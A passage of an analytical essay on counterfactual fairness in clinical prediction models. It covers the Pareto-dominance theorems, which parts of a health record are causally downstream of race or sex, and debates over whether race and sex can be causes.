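Whether Level 2 counts as fair depends on what we call the prediction. Kusner and colleagues train a function of U, which is fair by Lemma 1. But the patient receives the reported average, and a lemma in the appendix of Nilforoshan and colleagues shows that a rule of this kind is fair only if the average decision across a person's possible counterfactual records equals their actual decision. The susceptibility model fails this test. A Level 2 predictor can pass in the exception to Theorem 2, where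 race shifts each recorded variable by a fixed amount, because the inferred values of U are then the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

### Theorem 1 and Pareto dominance

Theorem 2 describes which decision rules are fair. To assess what fairness costs, Nilforoshan and colleagues give each decision maker a utility function, which measures how much they value admitting an applicant with a given record. In the admissions example it is

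u(x) = P(the applicant would graduate if admitted) + λ,

where λ is a bonus that applies only to applicants from an underrepresented target group. Everyone wants more graduates, and λ, which is zero or more, represents how much a particular decision maker also values diversity.

A policy is Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good for every decision maker and better for at least one. It is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision maker strictly prefers the alternative. A strongly dominated policy is therefore not even a reasonable compromise between decision makers who want different things.

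The simulation has 100,000 hypothetical applicants, about a third of them in the target group. On average, applicants in this group have had fewer educational opportunities, so they are less prepared and have lower test scores. The college can admit half of all applicants and sees only race and test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues set λ to 1/4 and calculated the best policy under each of several definitions of fairness. Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was to admit each applicant with probability 1/2.

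This lottery is strongly dominated. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would take just as many students from the target group, and more of its students would graduate. It could then give a few more places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery. Anyone who values graduates, with or without a preference for diversity, would choose this policy over the lottery.

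Theorem 1 extends the finding to path-specific fairness, which forbids the protected attribute from affecting decisions along causal paths judged unfair but allows it along others. For example, an admissions committee might accept the effect of race through academic preparation but object to its effect through access to test coaching. Counterfactual fairness is the special case that forbids every path. According to the theorem, for almost every probability distribution of people's actual and counterfactual records, any path-specifically fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated.

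If the variables' values have finitely many possible combinations, each distribution is a point in a geometric space, and "almost every" means that the exceptions together have zero volume. Similarly, a dart thrown at a board has zero probability of hitting its exact centre. Nilforoshan and colleagues generalise this idea to infinitely many dimensions.

Intuitively, the proof works by counting constraints. An undominated policy must set a threshold for each group and accept everyone above it and nobody below. With two groups, the budget determines one threshold, and a single fairness equation would determine the other. But path-specific fairness imposes several equations, and the remaining ones can hold only by coincidence.

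The theorem depends on the following assumptions.

- **A limited budget.** The decision maker can give a positive decision to only a fraction of people.
- **Agreement within groups.** Decision makers agree on whether a positive decision about a given person is worthwhile, and on how to rank people within each group. They may disagree about how to weigh one group against another.
- **Smooth variation.** Utility varies continuously across people, with no large clusters at exactly the same value, and each group contains some people for whom a positive decision is worthwhile.
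- **Overlap between groups.** The definition of fairness compares average decisions among people who share some summary of their records, and at least two values of this summary must occur in every group.

The overlap assumption fails for counterfactual fairness because the comparison uses the whole record. The record includes race, so no value of it can occur in more than one racial group. The 2022 paper presents counterfactual fairness as covered by Theorem 1, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions cannot hold here. They point instead to Theorem 2, which gives a much stronger result under slightly different conditions. The case that counterfactual fairness makes decisions worse therefore rests mainly on Theorem 2. If fair decisions can depend only on age, they ignore any other information in the record about who would benefit.

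### From college admissions to medicine

Theorem 2 applies directly to medicine because it involves no budget, utility or outcome. If age is the only variable in a chart that race does not influence, and the theorem's other conditions hold, a fair clinical model can use only age.

The harm from restricting a model's inputs is in some ways clearer in medicine than in admissions. Colleges have a limited number of places, but a hospital can often test everyone who would benefit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as an example. If early treatment is worth 50 times as much to a person with diabetes as the test costs, screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Suppose that people in their forties have an average risk of 1%, but one of them has a risk of 10% because of their weight. A rule based only on age would screen nobody in this group and miss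 that patient, and no other patient would benefit, because tests are not scarce.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also study a scarce resource, a programme that offers extra care to patients with complex needs. They use a synthetic copy of hospital records for about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients, and assume that there are places for 2% of patients. If a model enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of those enrolled would actually have high costs and 205 would be Black. Requiring equal false negative rates for Black and White patients would lower these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained model missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them, and equalising the rates made it harder for Black patients to enrol.

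This is a realistic case in which a fairness constraint harms the group it is supposed to help, but the constraint is not counterfactual fairness, which would require a causal model of the records. The effect was reversed among women aged 25 to 34, for whom the same constraint increased the number of Black patients enrolled.

Theorem 1 is harder to apply when people disagree about what a high score should lead to. A high predicted risk of death might get one patient closer monitoring and lead a surgeon to refuse to operate on another. We can apply the theorem to either decision separately by defining utility as the benefit of monitoring or of surgery. But a single score is often used for both, and an error that helps a patient in one setting may harm them in the other. We cannot say whether a fair score is dominated until we know how doctors will use it.

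Decision makers may also rank patients differently within a group. One doctor might want to give places in the care programme to the sickest patients, and another to those it would help most. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that the programme's benefit to a patient had a correlation of only 0.05 with the patient's number of chronic conditions, so these priorities could lead to quite different choices. Theorem 1 still implies that each doctor would usually prefer some other policy to a fair one, but it no longer guarantees that both would prefer the same one.

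The utilities in these theorems also depend only on who receives a positive decision and what they gain from it, so they leave out any objection a patient might have to race affecting their care, even if the result is better on average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone could favour a fair process on principle, or because it builds trust that leads to better health later. But they argue that proponents of formal definitions have often not made this case, and that without it we should judge policies by their consequences. Judging by consequences is reasonable in medicine, where an uninformative model can leave serious disease untreated. It is also difficult, as Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires estimating each policy's effects and finding out what people value.

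### Whether the recorded outcome is the right yardstick

Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that the apparent loss of efficiency comes from measuring success with biased data. In the care programme, the outcome was medical cost. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were more likely to have at least five active chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. A policy that looks less efficient at finding high-cost patients might therefore be no worse at finding sick ones.

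*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) formalizes this reply by proving that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy can disappear if the goal is to predict accurately in an unbiased population instead of the biased one that produced the data. A model that learned to associate race with disease because doctors tested one group more often would do worse in the unbiased population, and a counterfactually fair model could do better.

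The proof assumes that the association between the protected attribute and the outcome is "purely spurious". Roughly, this means that once we know race and the parts of the record that race does not influence, the rest of the record must not add anything to the prediction. This might be true if race affected only how doctors record a disease, but it is not true in the heart-disease graph, where race influences cholesterol and cholesterol contributes to the disease itself. The paper lists the assumption as a limitation and suggests that future work could relax it.

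*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) argues instead that, under causal definitions, "fairness and utility are almost always in a trade-off". It suggests that researchers who find no trade-off have often studied other criteria, such as equalized odds or calibration.

A better outcome measure would change what counts as a loss, but it would not make more decision rules fair, because the proof of Theorem 2 does not use the outcome. Even if a hospital replaced recorded diagnoses with a perfect measure of disease, a fair model would still have to predict the disease from age alone if age were the only recorded variable that race did not influence and the theorem's other conditions held.

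## Which clinical variables are downstream of race or sex

Kashyap and colleagues think the non-descendant rule would leave a model too little of a patient's record to use. They reject the rule for health records because "most clinical variables could be causal descendants of the sensitive attribute".

The claim is hedged, but even "could be" matters because Lemma 1 guarantees fairness only if every input is a non-descendant. A developer who wants that guarantee has to leave out any variable whose status is in doubt. To keep a variable, the developer has to rule out every path to it from race. Evidence that doctors treat Black and White patients alike would not be enough, because race could still affect the variable through income or housing.

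A variable can differ between racial groups without being a descendant of race, since the two may share a cause, as race and age did in the migration example. But many of the usual explanations for a racial gap only add a step between race and the variable. If Black patients get fewer heart procedures because segregation has left them near worse-equipped hospitals, race still influences procedures through the hospital. An explanation counts against descent only if it lies upstream of race, as ancestry and migration do.

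### The papers behind the claim

Kashyap and colleagues cite three papers, none of which counts the descendants of race or sex. *Implicit bias in healthcare* (Gopal, Chetty and colleagues, 2021) reviews the literature on unconscious bias and its effects on clinical practice, research and decisions. In *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues (2023) review 81 studies published between 2011 and 2021, of which 70 found some bias and 11 found none. Race was the most common subject, with 46 studies, and 11 dealt with gender.

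Many of these studies used the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair groups with good or bad qualities. Attitudes do not appear in a patient's chart, so they matter here only if they change decisions. Twenty studies combined the test with vignettes, short descriptions of a patient in which researchers vary a trait such as race. All 20 found bias on the test, but in seven, decisions did not differ between versions of the patient. In another study, 210 American health care providers showed strong bias against Black and Hispanic people on the test, but medical records revealed no corresponding difference in how they treated high blood pressure.

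In *An Intersectional Approach to Understanding Barriers to Healthcare for Women*, Vohra-Gupta, Petruzzi and colleagues (2022) studied access to care using survey answers from 128,355 American women. About 29% had at least one barrier to care, such as having no usual source of care or having delayed treatment. Compared with White women, Hispanic women had 8% higher odds of a barrier and Black women had 8% lower odds. The sample included no men, so the study cannot show how sex affects access.

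These differences are small, but the analysis may miss part of the effect of race. When Vohra-Gupta and colleagues compared single and partnered women of each race, for example, they held income, education and insurance constant. All three may be mediators between race and access, and holding a mediator constant hides any influence that passes through it. Lack of insurance had the strongest association with barriers of any factor in the study.

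The three papers give good reason to think that race can affect what clinicians do, and weaker evidence that it affects access. We have to look at each type of entry to judge whether most of a record is downstream.

### Exposures and visits

Race can affect people's health before they become patients, through where they live, what they earn and the air they breathe. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a race or a segregated city, so the evidence comes from history and comparisons between groups. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the higher rate of type 2 diabetes among Black Americans to differences in socioeconomic status that probably raise their risk. If they are right, a patient's blood sugar is a descendant of race.

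For some diseases, ancestry better explains the correlation with race. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry because they are more likely to inherit the gene variant that causes it. Classifying a child differently would not change the child's genes. In a graph where race means social classification, ancestry influences both race and the disease, so having the disease is not a descendant of race, even though the two are strongly correlated. Its complications might still be descendants of race if race affects how well doctors treat the disease.

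The number of visits is harder to classify. The unequal access and trust that Kashyap and colleagues describe would make it a descendant of race. Yet their causal graph groups visits with other demographic variables and illnesses known before the visit, as confounders that race does not influence. They justify this by treating visits as a stand-in for unrecorded social conditions connected to race.

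Under their graph, the non-descendant rule would let a model use visit counts and earlier illnesses, which can be quite informative, so the rule would be more practical than they suggest. But the graph is hard to reconcile with their own account of access. If people visit less because the health system has treated their racial group badly, visits are downstream of race.

### Measurement

The best evidence about measurement comes from pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through the finger. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that the National Health Service in England had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units with blood samples taken at the same time. They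 measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a proxy.

On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. This difference matters because patients monitored at home were told to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When a darker-skinned patient's true level was 92% or lower, the worst device read above 94% in 62% of measurements, compared with 27% for lighter-skinned patients. Across the five devices, this error was 2.3 to 7.1 times as common in patients with darker skin, but false alarms were less common.

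Because the blood samples gave the true oxygen level, differences in lung disease cannot explain the gap. There is also a plausible physical mechanism. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes the error to melanin and to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. The pattern is similar for recorded race. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case, cites a study of patients whose oximeters read 92 to 96%. Among them, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had a true level below 88%.

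Even so, this may not make the error a descendant of race. Skin tone affects the reading, but being classified as Black does not change a person's skin tone. In a more natural causal graph, ancestry affects skin tone, and skin tone affects how other people classify someone. The error then shares causes with race but is not downstream of it.

A developer who used this graph could follow the non-descendant rule and still keep the error. The model would then underestimate how ill some Black patients were while still satisfying the condition in Lemma 1. The developer could avoid this by also protecting skin tone, as ancestral closure would require, or by defining race to include skin tone, which would make the error a descendant of race.

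The reading as a whole may be downstream of race in any case. If pollution in segregated neighbourhoods damages people's lungs, it lowers their true oxygen level and therefore the reading.

### Tests and missing results

A test result enters the record only if someone orders the test. Let T be the patient's true value, and let O be 1 if a doctor orders the test and 0 if not. The recorded result is then

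R = T if O = 1, and R = blank if O = 0.

Suppose race does not influence T but does influence O. Then R is still a descendant of race, because if some patients' race had been different, their charts would have had a number instead of a blank, or the reverse. Removing the patients with blanks would not solve this, because race would then affect who remained in the data.

Chang and colleagues found small racial gaps in how often patients had blood counts and troponin tests. The study was observational, and despite the matching, the patients may still have differed in ways that mattered to their doctors. If race does explain the gaps, it changed whether about two patients in a hundred had each test. Even that small effect would make the data field for each test a descendant of race, and the rule would remove the field for every patient.

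Treatment also changes later entries in a patient's record. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* describes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, which improved the outcomes the model learned from. If race or sex influences whether a patient gets an effective treatment, it also influences the patient's later test results and survival.

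### Diagnosis

There is unusually clear evidence that a patient's race and sex can affect the diagnosis of lupus, an autoimmune disease. In *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care*, Howren, Tran and colleagues (2026) sent 1,031 American primary care physicians a written case of a patient with fever, joint pain, fatigue and sensitivity to sunlight. The survey software randomly described the patient as a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man, and kept the rest of the case the same. Physicians named their three most likely diagnoses, then saw laboratory results and gave a final diagnosis. The table compares their answers with how often doctors diagnose lupus in each group in California.

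| Patient in the case | New lupus diagnoses per 100,000 people a year | Physicians who initially listed lupus | Physicians whose final diagnosis included lupus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 30.5 | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| White woman | 5.3 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Black man | 2.1 | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| White man | 0.6 | 55.3% | 59.5% |

Most of the initial difference was due to sex. With the two racial groups combined, 70% of physicians listed lupus for a woman and 58% for a man, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. With the sexes combined, the figures were 66% for Black patients and 62% for White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance with this number of physicians. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that perceived sex affects the diagnosis of lupus, but only suggestive evidence that perceived race does. The differences between the four groups were smaller after physicians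 saw the laboratory results.

Race and sex also seemed to affect which alternative diagnoses physicians considered. They listed conditions less related to lupus, such as sexually transmitted infections, for 15.8% of the Black men and 5.1% of the White women. Of the 21 physicians who suggested sarcoidosis, another inflammatory disease, 19 had seen a Black patient.

Howren and colleagues treat lupus as the correct diagnosis and interpret its lower rate of diagnosis in men as error. But lupus is much more common in women, so a physician who sees identical symptoms in a man and a woman has some reason to suspect it more in the woman. Whether the physicians were biased or reasoning well, their diagnosis depended on the patient's sex, so it is a descendant of sex under the rule.

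An initial suspicion also seems to affect the rest of the record. Of the physicians who listed lupus, 79% ordered a test for antinuclear antibodies, a standard next step, compared with 53% of those who did not. Some of this gap may be because more thorough physicians both thought of lupus and ordered more tests, but suspecting a disease plausibly makes a doctor more likely to test for it.

Specialists showed a similar tendency in an earlier experiment, *Are We Missing Lupus in Males?* (Simard, Chaichian and colleagues, 2021). Given cases with identical histories, symptoms and blood results, rheumatologists were less likely to diagnose lupus in men, especially White men. According to the Lupus Foundation of America, 41 rheumatologists interviewed about such findings pointed to the typical patients used in medical training as one possible cause. There may also be a feedback loop, since figures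 for how common lupus is in men depend on diagnoses. If doctors miss cases in men, the figures will be too low, making doctors more likely to keep missing cases.

Evidence on schizophrenia is less clear. Kashyap and colleagues cite research that found overdiagnosis in Black patients and attributed it to how clinicians interpret mood symptoms. They also cite higher rates of schizophrenia diagnosis in Black than in White patients after psychosis. Unlike the lupus experiment, these comparisons involved different patients, whose symptoms may have differed, so they can't establish that clinicians read the same symptoms differently depending on race. But the diagnosis would still be a descendant of race if poverty or discrimination had made the symptoms more common in Black patients.

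Sex may affect the diagnosis of heart attacks by influencing patients' symptoms. It may also affect how doctors interpret those symptoms, because of what they expect to see. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that women and minority patients having heart attacks are more likely than others to be sent home without a diagnosis or treatment. Kashyap and colleagues cite studies that link missed diagnoses in women to symptoms that differ from the typical pattern in men. A vignette experiment that described male and female patients with the same symptoms could detect whether doctors respond differently to each sex, but not whether sex affects the symptoms.

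### Treatment

Meidert and colleagues reviewed studies with conflicting results on whether a patient's race affects treatment decisions. In one, 436 physicians made different decisions about simulated patients in pain depending on the patient's race and social class. In another, 99 physicians' prescriptions varied with the patient's race and with the physician's own gender and mental burden. But 422 health care providers who read about Black or White patients recommended the same treatments for both, as did 33 physicians who met standardized patients (people who play a patient from a script). In another study, the patient's race affected physicians' diagnoses but not the treatment they recommended.

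These results do not necessarily conflict, because race might matter more for some decisions than for others. When treating pain, for example, a doctor has little evidence besides what the patient says. The effect of race may also depend on how a clinic works. In one experiment, physicians who could exchange information through a structured network made more accurate decisions and showed no bias, while the control group's recommendations differed between groups of patients. An arrow from race to treatment might therefore appear in one hospital's data but not another's, so a developer could not assume that a list of non-descendants from one hospital would hold elsewhere.

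*Medical bias can be deadly*, a 2021 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, cites an analysis of more than 3 million American hospital admissions in which Black patients and those from other underrepresented groups received up to 10% fewer early treatments for heart problems than White patients. The article attributes this gap to bias, but a comparison of admissions cannot separate doctors' decisions from differences in hospitals, insurance or severity of illness. Several of these differences could also result from race, so the gap is better evidence that treatment is a descendant of race than that doctors are biased.

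The vignette studies that found no difference cannot show that treatment is a non-descendant of race. They tested only the path from the doctor's perception of the patient to the decision, but treatment also depends on the diagnosis, the test results and whether the patient came to the clinic. If any of these is downstream of race, so is the treatment.

### Notes and images

Clinical notes combine what the patient said, what the clinician noticed and what the clinician thought worth writing down. Race and sex could influence all three. In one study in Meidert and colleagues' review, 126 Portuguese nurses explained a patient's pain differently depending on the patient's gender when there was no diagnosis. Such an explanation might well end up in the patient's notes.

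Andersson, Salander and colleagues (2008), in *Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?*, point out that doctors may manage men and women differently because of bias, because the patients' needs differ, or because men and women express their needs differently. Removing the words "he" and "she" from a note would therefore not make it a non-descendant of sex. It would also be difficult to tell from the notes which of these influences was at work.

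Some models can predict a patient's recorded race from a medical image, so something in the image is correlated with race. Race may not be the cause, because ancestry might affect anatomy, and hospitals that serve different groups might use different machines. An image can also be a descendant of race even if a model cannot predict race from it, since the effect of race might vary between patients and cancel out on average. Like a blood test, an image exists only if someone ordered it, and the patient's race might affect that decision.

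### Why sex is different

Differences between men and women have fewer alternative explanations than differences between races. Race is tied to ancestry, family wealth and place of birth, all of which could affect health independently. A baby's sex is determined almost at random, regardless of these factors. So if men and women born in the same year have different rates of a disease, the difference is probably an effect of sex in some form, unless it arose from who survived or who entered the data.

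That effect can be biological, social or both. Howren and colleagues cite American registry estimates of 128.7 lupus cases per 100,000 women and 14.6 per 100,000 men. *Impact of sex disparities on the clinical manifestations*, which pooled 16 studies from many countries, had a similar ratio of about 9.3 women per man. Biology may explain much of this difference, but the experiments suggest that doctors also miss cases in men, and Howren and colleagues note that men may be slower to seek help.

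Men are more likely than women to have severe lupus at diagnosis, including kidney disease and a low platelet count. Delayed diagnosis could explain this too, in which case a man's platelet count reflects how men behave and how doctors respond to them. The disease may instead be more aggressive in men, and the count would then reflect male biology. The rule removes the platelet count under either explanation, even though doctors need to know it.

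Many other useful measurements are descendants of sex for purely physiological reasons. Pregnancy is one example. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is normally lower in women than in men, partly because of hormones and menstruation. A model without haemoglobin could not recognise severe anaemia, and leaving it out would not clearly make the model fairer to anyone. Measurements descend from race in this way less often, because most of the paths researchers have proposed from race to health run through how societies treat people. But high blood sugar damages a patient's eyes and kidneys even when poverty caused it, so a doctor still needs to know about it.

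### What a model could still use

The table below sorts common entries in a record by whether they are downstream of race or sex. "Disputed" means the answer depends on what race or sex stands for, or the evidence is too thin to decide. Experiments support only a few classifications, such as the one for sex and diagnosis. Most rest on group differences combined with a plausible mechanism.

| Entry in the record | Descendant of race? | Descendant of sex? |
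|---|---|---|
| Income and insurance | likely | likely |
| Neighbourhood and pollution | likely | disputed |
| Number of visits | likely | likely |
| Tests ordered, and their results | likely | likely |
| Diagnoses | likely | likely |
| Drugs and procedures | likely | likely |
| Clinical notes | likely | likely |
| Age at diagnosis or admission | likely | likely |
| Anatomy visible in images | disputed | likely |
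| Pulse oximeter error from skin tone | disputed | disputed |
| Gene variants outside the sex chromosomes | disputed | unlikely |
| Place of birth | disputed | unlikely |
| Race | protected | unlikely |
| Sex | unlikely | protected |
| Date of birth | unlikely | unlikely |

Age appears as a likely descendant of race and sex because its value depends on when it is measured. Race and sex do not affect how old someone is on a fixed date, such as 1 January, but they can affect when a person falls ill and when a doctor notices, and therefore the person's age at diagnosis. To use age safely, a developer would have to predict from a fixed date, not from the day of an admission.

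A model that avoided every likely or disputed descendant of race could use date of birth and sex. If sex were the protected attribute, the model could use date of birth, race, place of birth and most genetic data, although many records contain little of the latter. If both were protected, only date of birth would remain.

Kashyap and colleagues are therefore probably right that the rule fails for health records, although the papers they cite do not establish this. Their schizophrenia model used 1,570 features based on conditions, laboratory tests, procedures and prescriptions. Besides race, the other inputs were gender and ten measures of how often patients used different kinds of care. If those ten measures are also downstream of race, gender is the only input the rule would allow.

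They did not train a model using only non-descendants of race or sex to test its accuracy. The closest they came was removing the features whose averages differed most between groups. This selects variables by correlation, so it could remove a non-descendant such as age and keep a descendant whose average is similar in both groups.

The registry figures allow a rough estimate of how a model with so few inputs would perform for lupus. They imply that in a population with equal numbers of men and women, about 90% of people with lupus would be women, compared with half of everyone else. A model that used only sex would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.70, counting ties as half. It would give every woman the same predicted risk, about 1 in 780. Adding date of birth would separate older women from younger ones, but a woman with the fever, joint pain and sensitivity to sunlight described in Howren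 and colleagues' case would still get the same prediction as a healthy woman born on the same day.

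## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

Sorting the variables in a patient's record into descendants and non-descendants of race makes sense only if race can be a cause. Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether it can, and their positions lead to very different lists of variables a model may use.

A single chart entry shows the differences. Suppose a Black patient's chart lists a fasting blood sugar of 130 milligrams per decilitre, just above the 126 at which doctors diagnose diabetes. The chart contains that number because the patient's blood sugar reached that level and because someone ordered the test. Race might have influenced either the patient's blood sugar or the decision to test it.

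### No causation without manipulation

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland defines the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it. We can never observe both outcomes, but both must be possible for the same person. Holland therefore limits causes to whatever "could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". The experiment can be unethical or impractical, as long as we can conceive of it. The legal scholar James Greiner recounts in *Causation and Manipulation* that Holland and his fellow statistician Donald Rubin turned this into a motto, "no causation without manipulation".

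Holland compares three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. Coaching by her teacher can be a cause, because we can imagine the same woman without the coaching. Her own studying is a harder case, because an experimenter cannot really impose it. Her being a woman is not a cause, because changing it would make her a different "unit". Saying that she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men on average.

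If race is not a cause, no arrow leads from it to blood sugar or to any other variable. The more sensible conclusion is that counterfactual fairness has no meaning for race, because it is defined by what would have happened to the same patient with a different race. Alternatively, we could count every variable as a non-descendant of race, in which case Lemma 1 would make any model fair and we could use the whole record. Either way, the rule gives no reason to exclude blood sugar.

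In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland argues that race's main role in a causal study is to show how the effects of real causes differ between groups. For example, a drug might lower blood sugar more in one group than in another.

Holland admits that the boundary between causes and attributes is not sharp. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might only be a sign of genetic differences that also affected lung cancer. One critic replied that people who stopped smoking had lower cancer rates, which Holland sees as evidence that smoking is an activity rather than an attribute. Holland also doubts that a pupil's academic achievement can affect their choice of school, because it is hard to imagine achievement as a treatment. Most people would probably find this standard too strict.

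American courts already ask the kind of question that Holland rules out. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on employment law that directs judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", in this case a person's sex. This does not prove that the question is coherent, but rejecting it would mean rejecting a test used in employment law. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, which defends the structural causal model, says that Holland's motto, "no causation without manipulation", has become a dogma and made it taboo to call sex or race a cause.

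### Perceived race

Rubin later found a way to study race without giving up the motto. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying a decision maker's perception of a person's race instead of the race itself, because an experimenter can vary the perception, as the lupus survey did.

In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision maker first perceives the trait. Anything that happened before then cannot be an effect of the treatment.

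This separates the patient's blood sugar from the record of it. The patient's blood sugar was already high when they arrived at the clinic, so it is a non-descendant of the doctor's perception, even if poverty or segregation had raised it. The test was ordered afterwards, and if the doctor's perception influenced that decision, the recorded result is a descendant. If another clinic had recorded the result before this doctor met the patient, the recorded result is also a non-descendant.

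A model could then use the patient's income, neighbourhood and medical history up to the first meeting. The non-descendant rule becomes much more practical, but only because it no longer covers most of the ways in which race could affect health. For example, this version of the criterion would allow a model to use a patient's diabetes even if segregated housing had caused it.

Another difficulty is deciding whose perception counts. *Causation and Manipulation, V* notes that the approach works for a specific actor, such as a jury in a death penalty case or a firm accused of discrimination, but not for "the public" or all the employers in a country. A database that pools many hospitals' records contains the decisions of thousands of clinicians, who met each patient at different times. If perception is dated from when any clinician first sees the patient, possibly at birth, nearly everything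 in the record comes afterwards and could again be a descendant of perceived race or sex.

We could instead treat the model as the decision maker. It has access to a patient's race only through its inputs, so the treatment would be the value in the race field. Nothing else in the chart depends on what a developer enters in that field, so the non-descendant rule would exclude only the field itself, which amounts to fairness through unawareness.

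In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether we can separate the perception of race from other perceptions. They cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans led people to form beliefs about socioeconomic status and criminal records as well as race. Similarly, a doctor who sees a Black patient might make assumptions about the patient's diet and order a blood sugar test because of them. It is then hard to say whether the doctor responded to the patient's race or to the assumed diet.

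This is a serious problem for measuring discrimination, because the result depends on which beliefs the researcher holds constant. It matters less for deciding which variables are descendants of race. The test came after the doctor perceived the patient's race, and it is a descendant of that perception whether or not the perception included beliefs about diet.

It is also not always clear what an experiment has varied. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger points out that many experiments vary a signal of race, such as a name, and that what counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question.

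### Race as shorthand for many interventions

Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They describe an intervention on race as shorthand for a combination of narrower interventions, which might each be feasible but are "jointly impossible in practice". For the patient with high blood sugar, these might include changes to childhood neighbourhood, schools, family income and treatment by doctors. Drawing on a commentary by Clark and Madelyn Glymour, they argue that plausible causal chains of this kind allow us to say that unfairness is real, even if nobody could make all the changes together.

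This reading gives the longest list of descendants. The list includes blood sugar if any of the narrower interventions would have changed the patient's level or the decision to test it. The previous section mostly used this reading to classify clinical variables, because it counted paths through housing and income as well as through doctors' perceptions.

Kusner and colleagues do not say what the shorthand stands for, which is a weakness. Sickle cell disease, for example, is a descendant of race only if changing a person's race includes changing their ancestry. A developer has to decide whether it does before drawing the causal graph, and two developers could reasonably decide differently.

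Sex is easier to break down in this way. Doctors can change a patient's hormone levels, so an effect of testosterone on haemoglobin would count as causal even by Holland's standard. Someone who doubts that sex as a whole is a cause could therefore still accept that haemoglobin depends on one of its components.

Kusner and colleagues say that experiments that change the names on job applications vary one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reply that this only serves to justify assumptions that are convenient for causal modelling. In their view, we cannot say what a perception of race is until we have said what race is.

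### Modularity and the constructivist critique

Social constructivists hold that race and sex, as social categories, exist because of how societies organise and treat people. Some object to causal models of race. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that it is a mistake to look for discrimination by imagining an otherwise identical person of a different race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, trace the mistake to an assumption called modularity.

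A causal model is modular if we can replace one of its equations without changing the others. Every intervention relies on modularity. When we set race to a new value in the heart-disease graph, we assume that neighbourhood affects cholesterol as before.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because more women applied to competitive ones. Pearl's graph of the case has arrows from sex to department, from sex to admission and from department to admission. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the equations are

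D = f(S) and A = g(S, D).

To find the direct effect of sex on admission, we could imagine that everyone applied to the maths department, then compare their chances of admission with "male" and with "female" on the form. This requires g, the function that determines admission, to stay the same when we override f, the function that determines which department a person applies to.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that we can assume the categories of sex stay the same when social patterns, such as who applies to study maths, change. Maths has a reputation as a male subject partly because more men apply, and such patterns are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If women applied to maths as often as men, the categories would have changed, and admissions officers might respond differently to an applicant's sex.

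Relations of this kind are constitutive, not causal. A cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, whereas two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule and so do not cause it. Removing one hydrogen atom does not show us how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

A causal graph of religion might have an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass. If the graph is modular, we could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for every Catholic without changing what Catholicism is or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is.

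To argue that sex must be like this too, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The decision would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would not be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no wider social significance. They conclude that sex matters morally because of the social patterns that constitute it. The example shows that those patterns matter, but not that they are part of sex. If sex merely caused a pattern of disadvantage, that could also explain why it is worse to reject someone for being a woman than for having attached earlobes.

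If the critique is right, some arrows in a clinical graph are wrong. The final arrow into blood sugar is probably not one of them, because blood sugar is not part of what makes someone Black. But living with segregation might be part of what it means to be Black in the United States. If so, the graph should include neighbourhood in the protected attribute instead of drawing an arrow to it from race.

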